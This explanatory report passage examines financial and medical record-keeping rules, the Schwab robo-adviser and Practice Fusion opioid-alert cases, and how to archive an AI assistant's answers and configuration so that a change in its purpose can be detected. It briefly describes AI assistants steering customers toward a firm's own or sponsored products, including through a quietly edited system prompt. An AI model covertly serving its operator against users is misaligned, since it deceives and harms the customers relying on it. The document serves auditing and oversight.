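An investigator needs the insurer's old instructions to replay last year's assistant, and nobody outside the insurer knows whether it kept them. Finance is a sensible place to look for a duty to keep such material, because brokers and banks had to follow record-keeping rules long before they used chatbots.

Three kinds of record would help detect a change in purpose. Statements to customers establish the declared purpose. Output records, such as answers, recommendations or trades, show what the system did. Configuration records show who changed the system, when and how. The financial rules cover statements and output much more thoroughly than configuration.

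### What US brokers have to keep

The main US rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It applies to brokers and dealers, so it wouldn't cover the insurer's policy assistant. Suppose a brokerage puts an assistant on its website and promises that the assistant will find the best investment fund for each customer. A year later, the assistant seems to favour the brokerage's own funds.

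These are some of the minimum retention periods as of July 2026, from the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations:

| Record | What it could show | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Form CRS, a short summary of services, fees and conflicts of interest for ordinary investors | What the brokerage told customers | Six years from creation |
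| Messages to and from customers, and internal memos, about the firm's business | What the brokerage told customers, what the assistant answered, and what staff discussed | Three years |
| Daily records of trades | What customers ended up buying | Six years |
| Compliance and procedures manuals, with every revision | What the brokerage told its staff to do | Three years after the manual goes out of use |
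| Reports that staff use to look for unusual activity in accounts | What the monitoring software produced | 18 months |

The assistant's answers probably count as communications sent by the brokerage, which would then have to keep them for three years. That would be a much better archive than a consumer group could build, because it would contain real customers' questions and the full replies. But the rule gives access to the SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and state regulators, not to customers. If nobody became suspicious until the fourth year, the brokerage could already have discarded the oldest answers.

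It's less clear whether the brokerage has to keep the system prompt. The rule includes "sales scripts" among communications, and an instruction to mention the house funds first works much like a telephone salesperson's script. However, the wording might cover only scripts that firms must already keep under a separate law on swaps (a type of financial contract). A brokerage could also argue that a message to software isn't a communication.

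The rule is clearer about instructions for people. A brokerage must preserve each compliance and procedures manual, including updates and revisions, but the rule describes these manuals as covering compliance with the law and the supervision of "each natural person" associated with the firm. If the brokerage moved its instructions on conflicts of interest from the staff manual to a system prompt, this provision might no longer cover them.

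### The audit-trail alternative

Brokers that stored records electronically used to need a "write once, read many" format, which nobody could overwrite or erase. Amendments in 2022 introduced an alternative, according to CertFuel's *Broker-Dealer Books and Records*, a guide for people taking industry exams. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) says the amendments were meant to account for two decades of advances in record-keeping technology.

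Under the alternative, a broker can use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of the person responsible where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original record.

Suppose the brokerage's assistant tells a customer in March that a house fund charges 0.9% a year, and an employee changes the stored answer to 0.4% in June. The audit trail would show the original figure, the time of the edit and the employee's name. With the older kind of storage, the employee couldn't have overwritten the March answer. Either way, an investigator can recover what the customer saw.

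Now suppose the employee leaves the stored answers alone and adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to favour house funds. The system would store every later answer correctly. With no edits to record, the audit trail would show that the archive was intact but would not reveal the change to the assistant.

The same technology would work well for prompts. If the brokerage stored its system prompt as a record under this rule, each old version would survive with a date and probably a name. An automatic trail of the live prompt would also be less prone to error than xAI's collection of Grok prompts, which was updated by hand and was missing an important line. The bigger obstacle is doubt about whether the rule covers prompts.

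### A provision for replay

One part of Rule 17a-4 covers software changes, but only for reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts. Instead of keeping these reports for 18 months, a broker may generate them again when a regulator asks. This is a kind of replay, and the rule includes instructions for cases where a software change prevents it.

If the computer system has changed so much that it can't reproduce the report in its original format, the broker may run the historical data through the current system, but must attach a record explaining each system change that affected the reports. If the system can't reproduce the report in any format, the broker must provide the parameters it used at the time, including how often it ran the reports.

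A similar rule would be useful for the brokerage's assistant. The brokerage would put the archived questions to the current system and list any changes to the model, prompt, documents and tools with the results. If that was impossible, it would supply the old prompt and settings. But old settings are much less useful without the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn. The brokerage would also have to run each question many times because the assistant's answers can vary, whereas an ordinary report should be the same whenever the data and software are the same.

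### What FINRA suggests

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision. The *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is monitoring, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting" and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

FINRA presents these as suggestions rather than new duties. Its existing rules, including those on supervision, communications and record-keeping, still apply when a firm uses generative AI. The brokerage may therefore already have to keep its assistant's answers as communications, but a log of model versions remains optional.

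A version log would help show whether the developer had released a new model just before the assistant began to favour house funds. It would have to record more than the model's name, because OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest behaved very differently in August and October 2025. It also wouldn't reveal an edited system prompt, since the model version would stay the same.

A prompt log could fill that gap, depending on what the firm counts as a prompt. A log of only what the customer typed would leave out the brokerage's instructions. If the firm saves the whole input to the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, each logged answer comes with much of the configuration that produced it. An investigator could then see the day the instruction to favour house funds first appeared, but not who added it.

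FINRA also warns that an agent with a badly designed reward function could make decisions that harm investors. It suggests that firms test areas including privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. An assistant could do well on all of these and still steer customers towards the firm's own funds, much as the models in Wu and colleagues' study steered users towards sponsored flights. To catch this, a firm would have to add its own tests for conflicts of interest.

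### EU records of changes to trading software

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in which software decides how to place orders with little or no human involvement, deal with configuration more directly. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, as the European Commission adopted it in July 2016, requires an investment firm to record any material change to its trading software. The record has to let the firm determine when the change happened, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. (The logging duties in the EU's AI Act are separate.)

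For the brokerage's assistant, a record like this would settle most of the questions about responsibility that behavioural tests leave open. However, this duty wouldn't apply to an assistant that only recommends funds, because it isn't placing orders. The firm also has to judge which changes are material, and one extra sentence in a prompt may look trivial to the person adding it.

A record of a change also doesn't preserve the old version. An entry such as "adjusted fund ranking, approved by head of sales" would identify someone to question, but nobody could use it to run the previous ranking. To replay that ranking, the firm would have to keep the earlier software and its settings.

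### What regulators advise US banks

US banks have separate guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

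According to the guidance, developing a model well generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. A dated statement in a bank's files could be more precise than a slogan on its website, and that precision would make a later departure from the stated purpose easier to identify. The agencies also warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that even an accurate model can be risky if the bank misuses it.

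The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicts that 5% of a group of borrowers will default and 8% do, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. This is a stronger check than comparing old outputs with new ones, because it can reveal that a model was wrong from the start.

Whether an analysis of outcomes can reveal a change of purpose depends on which outcome the bank measures. Suppose a bank's model ranks savings accounts with the stated purpose of finding the one that pays each customer the most, and the bank then changes the ranking to favour accounts that pay less interest. A typical customer with $10,000 now earns 3.6% instead of 4.0%, losing $40 a year. If the bank judges the model by the share of customers who open the top-ranked account, that share might stay at 60%, and the analysis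 would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, the bank would have to measure the interest that customers receive.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor decisions. A ranking that makes the bank more money may not look like such a risk, at least until customers or regulators object.

Many banks buy models from other companies. Under the guidance, sound practice includes monitoring whether a vendor's model is accurate and remains "fit for purpose" and reliable. The guidance acknowledges that the vendor may withhold code and data. When a vendor's model is customised for a bank, sound practice also includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments. Such a record would help to distinguish the bank's changes from the vendor's, a problem the consumer group faced with the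 insurer and its supplier.

The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The part on documentation is two sentences long. The guidance contains no retention period and no request that banks keep superseded versions of a model, so a bank could follow it closely and still be unable to run last year's system.

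A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank's chat assistant, and the agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls under its own policies. If the assistant uses a conventional credit-scoring model as a tool, the guidance still covers that model.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There is no clear sign that they have published it. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) said in September that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

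### A guide for bank examiners

The OCC has since addressed part of this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it issued on November 4 for its own examiners. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including everyday uses such as customer service and fraud detection.

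In its framework, the OCC (2026) makes purpose the first of six "pillars", but defines it as the actions a system is permitted to take. This definition does not cover whose interests the system serves. A bank could permit its assistant to recommend savings accounts, then change the instructions so that it recommends the ones most profitable for the bank. The assistant would still be doing only what the bank had permitted.

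Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment and after a material change: what the system is and isn't designed to do, which data and systems it may access, and when a person should review or suspend it. A series of these documents would show how the bank's description of the system had changed. An investigator could compare each description with the system's answers from the same period.

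The framework also suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. That would be useful if an assistant misled only a small share of customers. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC also ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, so an assistant that only gives recommendations might receive less attention than a simpler program that can move money.

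### The case against Schwab's robo-adviser

A 2022 SEC case gives some idea of which records matter when a robo-adviser, software that chooses and manages investments for a client, serves the firm that runs it. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes charges against three investment-adviser subsidiaries of Charles Schwab over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's money in cash.

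From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures stated that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in clients' portfolios, and that its robo-adviser would seek optimal returns. Schwab also advertised that it charged no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

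Cash isn't suspicious in itself, because it makes a portfolio safer. To see why the comparison at equal risk matters, imagine a client with $100,000, of which 90% is in investments returning 6% a year and 10% is in cash paying 0.5%. The client earns $5,400 + $50 = $5,450. Suppose that a slightly more cautious set of investments, with no cash, carries the same overall risk and returns 5.6%, or $5,600. The cash then costs the client $150 a year. If the affiliated bank lends the $10,000 at 2.5%, it keeps $200. (All these figures are invented.)

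This comparison works like a conflict probe, since the client would be better off without the cash and the bank would be better off with it. Someone who saw only the 10% cash holding in the client's account couldn't tell whether the adviser was being cautious or earning money for its affiliate. An outsider with enough data on returns could perhaps have made the comparison and shown that the cash was costly, but it would have been much harder to show that Schwab knew this, or why it chose that amount.

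Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said that the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Clients' portfolios alone could hardly have established that claim about the company's reasons. In the SEC's summary, the case rests mainly on the contrast between what Schwab told clients and what its internal analyses showed, though the portfolios were still necessary because the harm came from the cash in them. SEC staff had examined the Schwab companies, which contributed to the investigation. A consumer group has no such power to inspect a firm's files.

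The subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no trial tested the evidence. They agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in disgorgement (giving up improper gains) and interest. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the robo-adviser's disclosures, advertising and marketing. The SEC had charged them with failing to disclose how the cash affected clients, and did not need to prove that the software had changed.

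The SEC also does not describe any change in how Schwab set the cash allocations between 2015 and 2018. If the method stayed the same, the disclosures were misleading throughout and the system's purpose did not drift. Even a perfect archive of clients' portfolios, with the same test repeated every month, might then have shown nothing unusual.

Internal analyses are useful only if they are kept until somebody asks for them. Brokers must keep internal memos for at least three years, so a firm under that rule could have discarded a March 2015 memo in March 2018, eight months before the end of the period the SEC complained about and more than four years before the settlement. The SEC charged the subsidiaries as investment advisers, which have their own record-keeping rule.

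## What do medical records preserve, and what did they miss at Practice Fusion?

The Schwab case may not have involved a change of purpose, but a case in medicine did. On July 6, 2016, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied medical records software, switched on a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for. The alert ran for almost three years. Prosecutors later published the rules that triggered it, along with the payments and emails behind it.

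The alert followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, which makes it simpler to study than the insurer's assistant. But the doctors were in much the same position as the insurer's customers, because the software ran on Practice Fusion's servers and the company could change what the doctors saw without asking them.

### How the alert came about

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies. They paid it to create clinical decision support (CDS), messages that prompt a doctor to consider a test or treatment for a particular patient. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, its talks with the opioid maker began in autumn 2013. One early idea was to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but the two companies instead built an alert to increase sales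 of extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours, and the approved label of the maker's leading product reserved it for severe, lasting pain that other treatments couldn't manage.

Prosecutors called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Brouwer (2020), reporting for the Vermont newspaper *Seven Days*, identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, by comparing documents cited in the court filings with others that named both companies.

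In spring 2015 Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and added, "We'll walk the client through the ROI." The contract, which took effect in March 2016, set a price of $959,700 and stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any particular one of the opioid maker's products. Practice Fusion later admitted that both sides understood the purpose was to increase prescriptions. An investigator who found only the contract would have had a false statement of the project's purpose.

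The opioid maker's marketing staff also helped to design the alert. In January 2016 one of them proposed a box for doctors to tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would make them reconsider the patient's treatment. In March the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to choose an immediate-release opioid if they started one. People at both companies read this guideline while developing the alert but left out its recommendations.

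By the end of November 2016 the alert had appeared during 21 million patient visits. Two weeks later, in a presentation to its client, Practice Fusion reported that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain than before, the lowest share of any drug group in the comparison. Doctors may give these drugs to the patients whose pain is hardest to treat, so this doesn't show that the drugs work less well. A lawyer for the opioid maker considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019, by which time the alert had appeared about 230 million times.

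### What the company admitted

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) divides this into a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeiture of the $959,700 from the contract, and $118,642,000 for civil claims. Prosecutors charged the company with taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so, but agreed to seek dismissal of both charges after three years if it kept to the terms. There was no trial, but Practice Fusion admitted the facts about the pain alert and gave up the right to contradict them if the prosecution went ahead.

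The civil settlement also covered allegations that the company did not admit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* lists kickbacks for thirteen other alerts, and false statements about whether doctors could export their patients' data, made to the body that certified the software. The admitted facts show that Practice Fusion's decision support began to serve an opioid maker in July 2016, but not that it had served only doctors and patients until then. By May 2014 the company had run a programme that a vaccine manufacturer paid for, so anyone relying on an archive begun in 2015 might have taken sponsored alerts to be normal for the software.

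Practice Fusion didn't report any of this itself. It repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and it tried to limit the documents it handed over. Prosecutors then carried out part of their investigation covertly. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

### Prescriptions before, during and after

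Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, measured the alert's effect on doctors' prescribing. Doctors who claimed federal incentive payments for using electronic records had to name their software. Li and Zhou linked the software each doctor named to the doctor's yearly number of prescription claims from 2013 to 2021 under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Their sample has about 57,000 doctors, of whom 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion. The rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other companies' software.

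These are the average yearly claims per doctor for long-acting opioids, the category that includes extended-release ones:

| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Anyone watching only Practice Fusion's doctors would have seen claims fall by 15% while the alert was running, because regulators were discouraging opioids everywhere. The other doctors' claims fell by 21%. The difference in differences is

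(13.7 − 16.2) − (13.9 − 17.5) = 1.1 claims per doctor per year.

Li and Zhou's full model also adjusts for each doctor's usual level of prescribing, for the year and area, and for the patients' age, health and other characteristics:

log(1 + claims) = β × (Practice Fusion doctor, 2016 or later) + doctor + area and year + patients + error.

The coefficient β measures the extra prescribing. One estimate compares 2016 to 2018 with 2013 to 2015, and a second compares 2019 to 2021 with the same baseline. Practice Fusion's doctors had 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims than expected while the alert ran, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year. After the company removed the alert, they had 11.6% more than expected.

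At least half of the yearly counts in the sample are zero, and adding 1 before taking the logarithm can distort percentages when there are many zeros. A Poisson model, which is designed for counts, gives similar figures of about 5% and 12%. The study also treats all of 2016 as a year with the alert, although the alert started in July, and all of 2019 as a year without it, although it ran until spring.

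### Could something else explain the rise?

A difference-in-differences analysis assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alert. Nobody can observe that directly, so Li and Zhou checked whether the groups had moved together before the alert. The gap between them in 2013 and 2014 was not significantly different from the gap in 2015. Because three years is a short history, they also calculated how far the trends could have diverged later without undermining the result. The effect remains significant at the 5% level if the later divergence was up to three quarters as large as the largest one before the alert. If it was equally large, the effect is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence on trends is fairly good, but a large unexplained divergence would undermine the result.

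Another check was whether these doctors had begun to prescribe more opioids of every kind. Their claims for short-acting opioids, which the opioid maker had no interest in promoting, did not rise significantly.

Patients could also have caused the increase after 2019, if those who became dependent on opioids while the alert was running kept asking for them. That should have raised the amount of medicine per patient, but Li and Zhou found no significant change in it. The number of patients receiving long-acting opioids, however, rose by 2.8% during the alert and 4.3% afterwards. Li and Zhou also looked at doctors who had moved to a new city after 2019 and so had mostly new patients. These doctors had about 14% more claims than expected, though there were so few of them that the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. For the larger group who had changed their main workplace, the increase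 was 15% and clearly significant.

Li and Zhou conclude that the alert changed doctors' habits. Its effect on outcomes therefore outlasted the change in the software. A regulator who looked only at prescriptions might have concluded in 2021 that Practice Fusion was still promoting opioids, two years after it had stopped.

### How late the evidence arrived

Practice Fusion could see the shift in prescribing within five months because the prescriptions passed through its own software. Outsiders had to wait for yearly data. Li and Zhou presented their work in 2024, five years after the alert ended and four years after the settlement.

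Li and Zhou also knew where to look, because prosecutors had already made the vendor, the drug and the dates public. A researcher without that information would have had to search all 190 products that remained after Li and Zhou dropped software unsuited to outpatient care. Testing each product for ten groups of drugs would take 1,900 comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, an effect would have to be about 4.2 times its standard error to count as significant. The estimate for long-acting claims during the alert was 3.9 times its standard error, so the search would probably have missed the effect on that measure.

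The number of doctors also mattered. With a tenth as many in each group, the ratio would have fallen from 3.9 to about 1.2, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. A vendor with a few hundred users could have had the same effect on each doctor without anyone being able to measure it. Prescribing data are much better for establishing harm, which a test of the software alone can't do. Li and Zhou also used them to find a possible remedy, since the lasting effect was smaller in states where more people had searched for Practice Fusion online after the settlement.

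### Invented patients, tested every month

A clinic, or a laboratory that certifies medical software, could have found the alert far sooner. It would have needed a set of invented patients whose records it entered in the software each month, saving every message that appeared. From the rules in the Statement of Facts, it is possible to work out what these patients would have triggered:

| Invented patient | Pain alerts from July 6, 2016 |
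|---|---|
| No pain score on file | A prompt to record one |
| Sprained ankle, two scores of 5 out of 10 in the past month, no history of opioids | A pain questionnaire, and a prompt to plan treatment from a menu that includes extended-release opioids |
| The same patient with two scores of 3 | Neither the questionnaire nor the menu |
| Chronic back pain, questionnaire already completed | The treatment menu |

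A test in early August would have shown all of these messages, none of which would have appeared in June. The alert appeared about 230 million times in roughly 33 months, or 7 million times a month, so someone who found it in the first month and acted could have prevented most of those appearances.

Unlike the insurer's assistant, Practice Fusion's software should have given the same patient the same alerts every time, so a single new alert would have proved that something had changed.

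The tester has to move the dates of the invented patients' pain scores forward each month so that the scores are always equally old. The software looked for scores from the previous three or four months, so a patient whose scores all dated from June would have stopped triggering the menu by November, and the tester could have mistaken this for the removal of the alert. The set also has to include patients with repeated pain scores. A tester who used only healthy patients would have seen the prompt to record a score, which looks harmless, and missed the menu.

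### Why the menu didn't reveal the sponsor

Doctors who reached the menu could choose from nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. The options were in alphabetical order, and opioid therapy was sixth, with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets. None of the options named a brand, so a tester couldn't have swapped names the way the consumer group does with the insurer's policies.

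The opioid maker could benefit from the alert without being named in it. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could expect most of the benefit if doctors prescribed more of them. An investigator might have guessed the sponsor from that market share. But this would not have shown that the alert was dishonest, because an honest alert that led to more of these prescriptions would have benefited the same company.

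A pain alert added in 2016 could also have had an innocent explanation, because an existing federal quality measure called for doctors to assess pain with a standard tool and document a follow-up plan. Running the same invented patients through other companies' software, as a concurrent control, would have shown whether those companies had added a similar alert.

Conflict probes would have revealed more. Under the CDC guideline, the patient with the sprained ankle should not start on an extended-release opioid, but the menu offered one without distinguishing it from the other options. A patient with a history of overdose would also have been a good test. The companies took most of the menu's options from a medical article that identified such a history as a risk factor and suggested ways to screen for opioid misuse, but they left both out of the alert. A doctor comparing these results with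 the guideline could have reported that the alert was medically poor in a way that favoured one class of drug.

That still isn't proof of payment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who approved the opioid option, had no experience of treating pain, so the company could plausibly have blamed incompetence. The contract, the revenue forecast and the emails ruled that out. The company later published more than 400 of the underlying documents online, as the settlement required, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.'s Resolution of Conspiracy* (2020).

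### A rule about who paid

A law could require the software to name the sponsor. A similar requirement already existed while the pain alert was running. To be certified under a voluntary US programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), medical-records software had to let doctors look up who had funded the development of a rule-based alert. This helps only if the vendor names the funder truthfully and a doctor thinks to check. According to Li and Zhou, the alert appeared to doctors to be unbiased medical information.

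ONC later required more disclosure for predictive tools, which learn patterns from data, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 2025, certified software that supplied such a tool had to show 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built the tool, who paid for it, what it was for and how its developer would monitor it. This longer list would not have applied to the pain alert, because the alert used fixed thresholds.

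ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, will remove the longer list, the source attributes for predictive tools. The rule came out on October 28. Most of it takes effect on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027. When ONC proposed the removal, it argued that nobody had demonstrated the attributes' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

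That may be a fair criticism if the aim is to help a busy doctor, who is unlikely to read 31 entries about a risk score. But the attributes give an investigator a declared purpose and a source of funding in one place. Dates would make them more useful, because a page that shows only the current sponsor doesn't reveal that there was a different one last year. Developers may take these pages down once the rule takes effect, so anyone who wants them as a baseline would need to save them before then.

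### What the audit logs record

Medical software keeps extensive logs, but most of the legal duties concern what people do with patients' records. For example, the Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. The standard is a single sentence and doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs.

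Such a log might show that a doctor opened a patient's chart at 10:14 and prescribed a drug at 10:20. It could help identify an employee who was reading a celebrity's records. It doesn't have to show that the doctor saw a new alert at 10:16, or that the vendor had added the alert the night before. "Activity" is broad enough to include software changes, so a careful company could log them, but the rule doesn't specifically require this.

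ONC's certification criteria have a similar emphasis, covering tamper-resistant logs, audit reports and the auditing of actions on health information. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the office originally proposed removing all three. The final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, which would include these three, according to an investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026).

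The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued stricter rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. These rules apply to records that the FDA's other regulations require, such as data from drug trials and factories. Like the SEC's audit-trail alternative for brokers, Part 11 requires a secure, time-stamped trail of changes and deletions, so that an inspector can recover earlier entries.

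Part 11 also comes closer to recording changes in software, because it requires companies to control revisions to their systems' documentation and keep a time-ordered trail of them. If that documentation includes an alert's rules, an investigator could see when they changed. But as with the EU's records for trading software, nobody could run the old version from this trail. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some parts of the regulation, including the audit-trail requirement, although companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in the FDA's other rules. Part 11 usually doesn't cover a clinic's ordinary patient records, so it would have been little help at Practice Fusion.

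### Approved plans for changing a device

The FDA deals most directly with changes in a tool's logic when the tool is a medical device. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test each change, and its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

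Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows it to retrain the model on scans from new types of scanner. The plan sets the accuracy the new version must reach, and the company documents each update and its test results. An investigator with access to these files would have a dated record of what changed and why. The FDA's guidance also requires the changes to keep the device within its intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to turn the stroke detector into a tool for recommending a sponsor's drug.

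But intended use is usually a medical description, such as "helps doctors detect strokes", and need not specify whose financial interests the software may serve. A manufacturer might adjust the alert threshold so that more patients qualify for an expensive treatment, and argue that the intended use had not changed. The required accuracy tests would catch this only if they counted unnecessary alerts as well as missed strokes.

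Much decision support doesn't count as a medical device, because a 2016 law excludes certain software that gives doctors recommendations if the doctors can independently review the basis for them. The pain alert listed treatments and left the choice to the doctor, so Practice Fusion could probably have argued for this exclusion.

| Rule | Logs people's actions? | Logs changes in a tool's logic? | Would it have recorded the pain alert's arrival? |
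|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls | Yes | Not specifically | Probably not |
| ONC's audit criteria | Yes | Not specifically | Probably not |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, for records the FDA requires | Partly, through system documentation | No, for ordinary patient records |
| ONC's 31 source attributes | No | No, they describe the current tool | No, they covered only predictive tools from 2025 |
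| FDA change control plans | No | Yes, for changes in the plan | Probably not, and they didn't exist until 2022 |

### What the settlement added

Prosecutors wrote some of the missing duties into the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep every version of its code that it used in testing, certification or surveillance for a government programme. An investigator could then run the invented patients through the old code years later. But this duty might not have covered a sponsored alert that played no part in certification, and the pain alert could have been one.

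The settlement also required an outside organisation to approve each sponsored alert before it went live. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required the organisation to hire medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor, who would check that the alert was medically appropriate and commercially neutral. This review checked whose interests the software served, which none of the logging rules do. It depended on the experts knowing that an alert had a sponsor, and therefore on the company being honest about its contracts.

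These terms applied to one company for about three years. In March 2022 prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the oversight organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), it paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension.

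## What must be kept for a comparison to count as evidence?

Practice Fusion had to keep its old code only after prosecutors had caught it. The consumer group can't impose such a duty on the insurer, so it has to build its own archive before it suspects anything. The archive also has to withstand scrutiny from the insurer's lawyers, who will look for anything missing.

### What to save

| Item | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
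|---|---|---|
| Questions | Every word, in the original order, with any earlier messages in the conversation | A different order can look like several weeks of drift |
| Answers | The full text, including refusals, errors and blanks | Nobody can score the answers again or see how the assistant described each policy |
| Model and route | The product, the website or API, the type of account, the reported version and the token counts | Two very different systems can share one name |
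| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, tools and memory | Switching off reasoning can look like a new objective |
| Configuration, if available | System prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and filters | Nobody can replay the old system |
| Scoring | The rules, the software, and the version and prompt of any scoring model | A new scorer can create a change or hide one |
| Dates | The time of every request, with the time zone | Nobody can match a change to a software release or a contract |
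| Repeats | Many answers to each question, spread over several days | Nobody can tell a change from ordinary variation |
| Circumstances | Prices, policy terms and the insurer's promise to customers | A price cut can look like favouritism, and there is no declared purpose to compare with |

Twenty questions with 100 answers each, at about 300 words an answer, take up only roughly 4 megabytes. The configuration is harder to record, because the insurer's website shows almost none of it. The group should note what it tried and failed to find out, since a blank entry could also mean that nobody looked.

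### After the old model is gone

Developers regularly withdraw old models, and a deployer can overwrite a system prompt in seconds. After that, stored answers may be the only direct evidence of how the assistant used to behave. They also record what the assistant told people, which a replay may not reproduce.

But nobody can collect more of them. Suppose the group has n old answers, 30% of which recommend the house policy, and can collect as many new ones as it likes. The smallest rise that it would detect 80% of the time is roughly

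2.8 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ n).

That is 13 points with 100 old answers, 6.4 with 400 and 3.2 with 1,600, so it makes sense to collect many more answers at the start than the group seems to need.

Stored answers also can't show how the system would have responded to a question nobody asked at the time. If the insurer argues that its assistant always preferred the house policy for customers who worried about slow claims, but no archived question mentioned slow claims, only a replay could test this. In a replay, investigators can change one layer at a time to find what caused a change in behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a court might one day have a withdrawn model run again. The insurer would still have to supply its old prompt, documents and tools.

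### Showing that nobody altered the files

The insurer may suggest that the group edited the old answers. The group can rebut this with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash, so if the archive's hash matches last year's, its contents have not changed.

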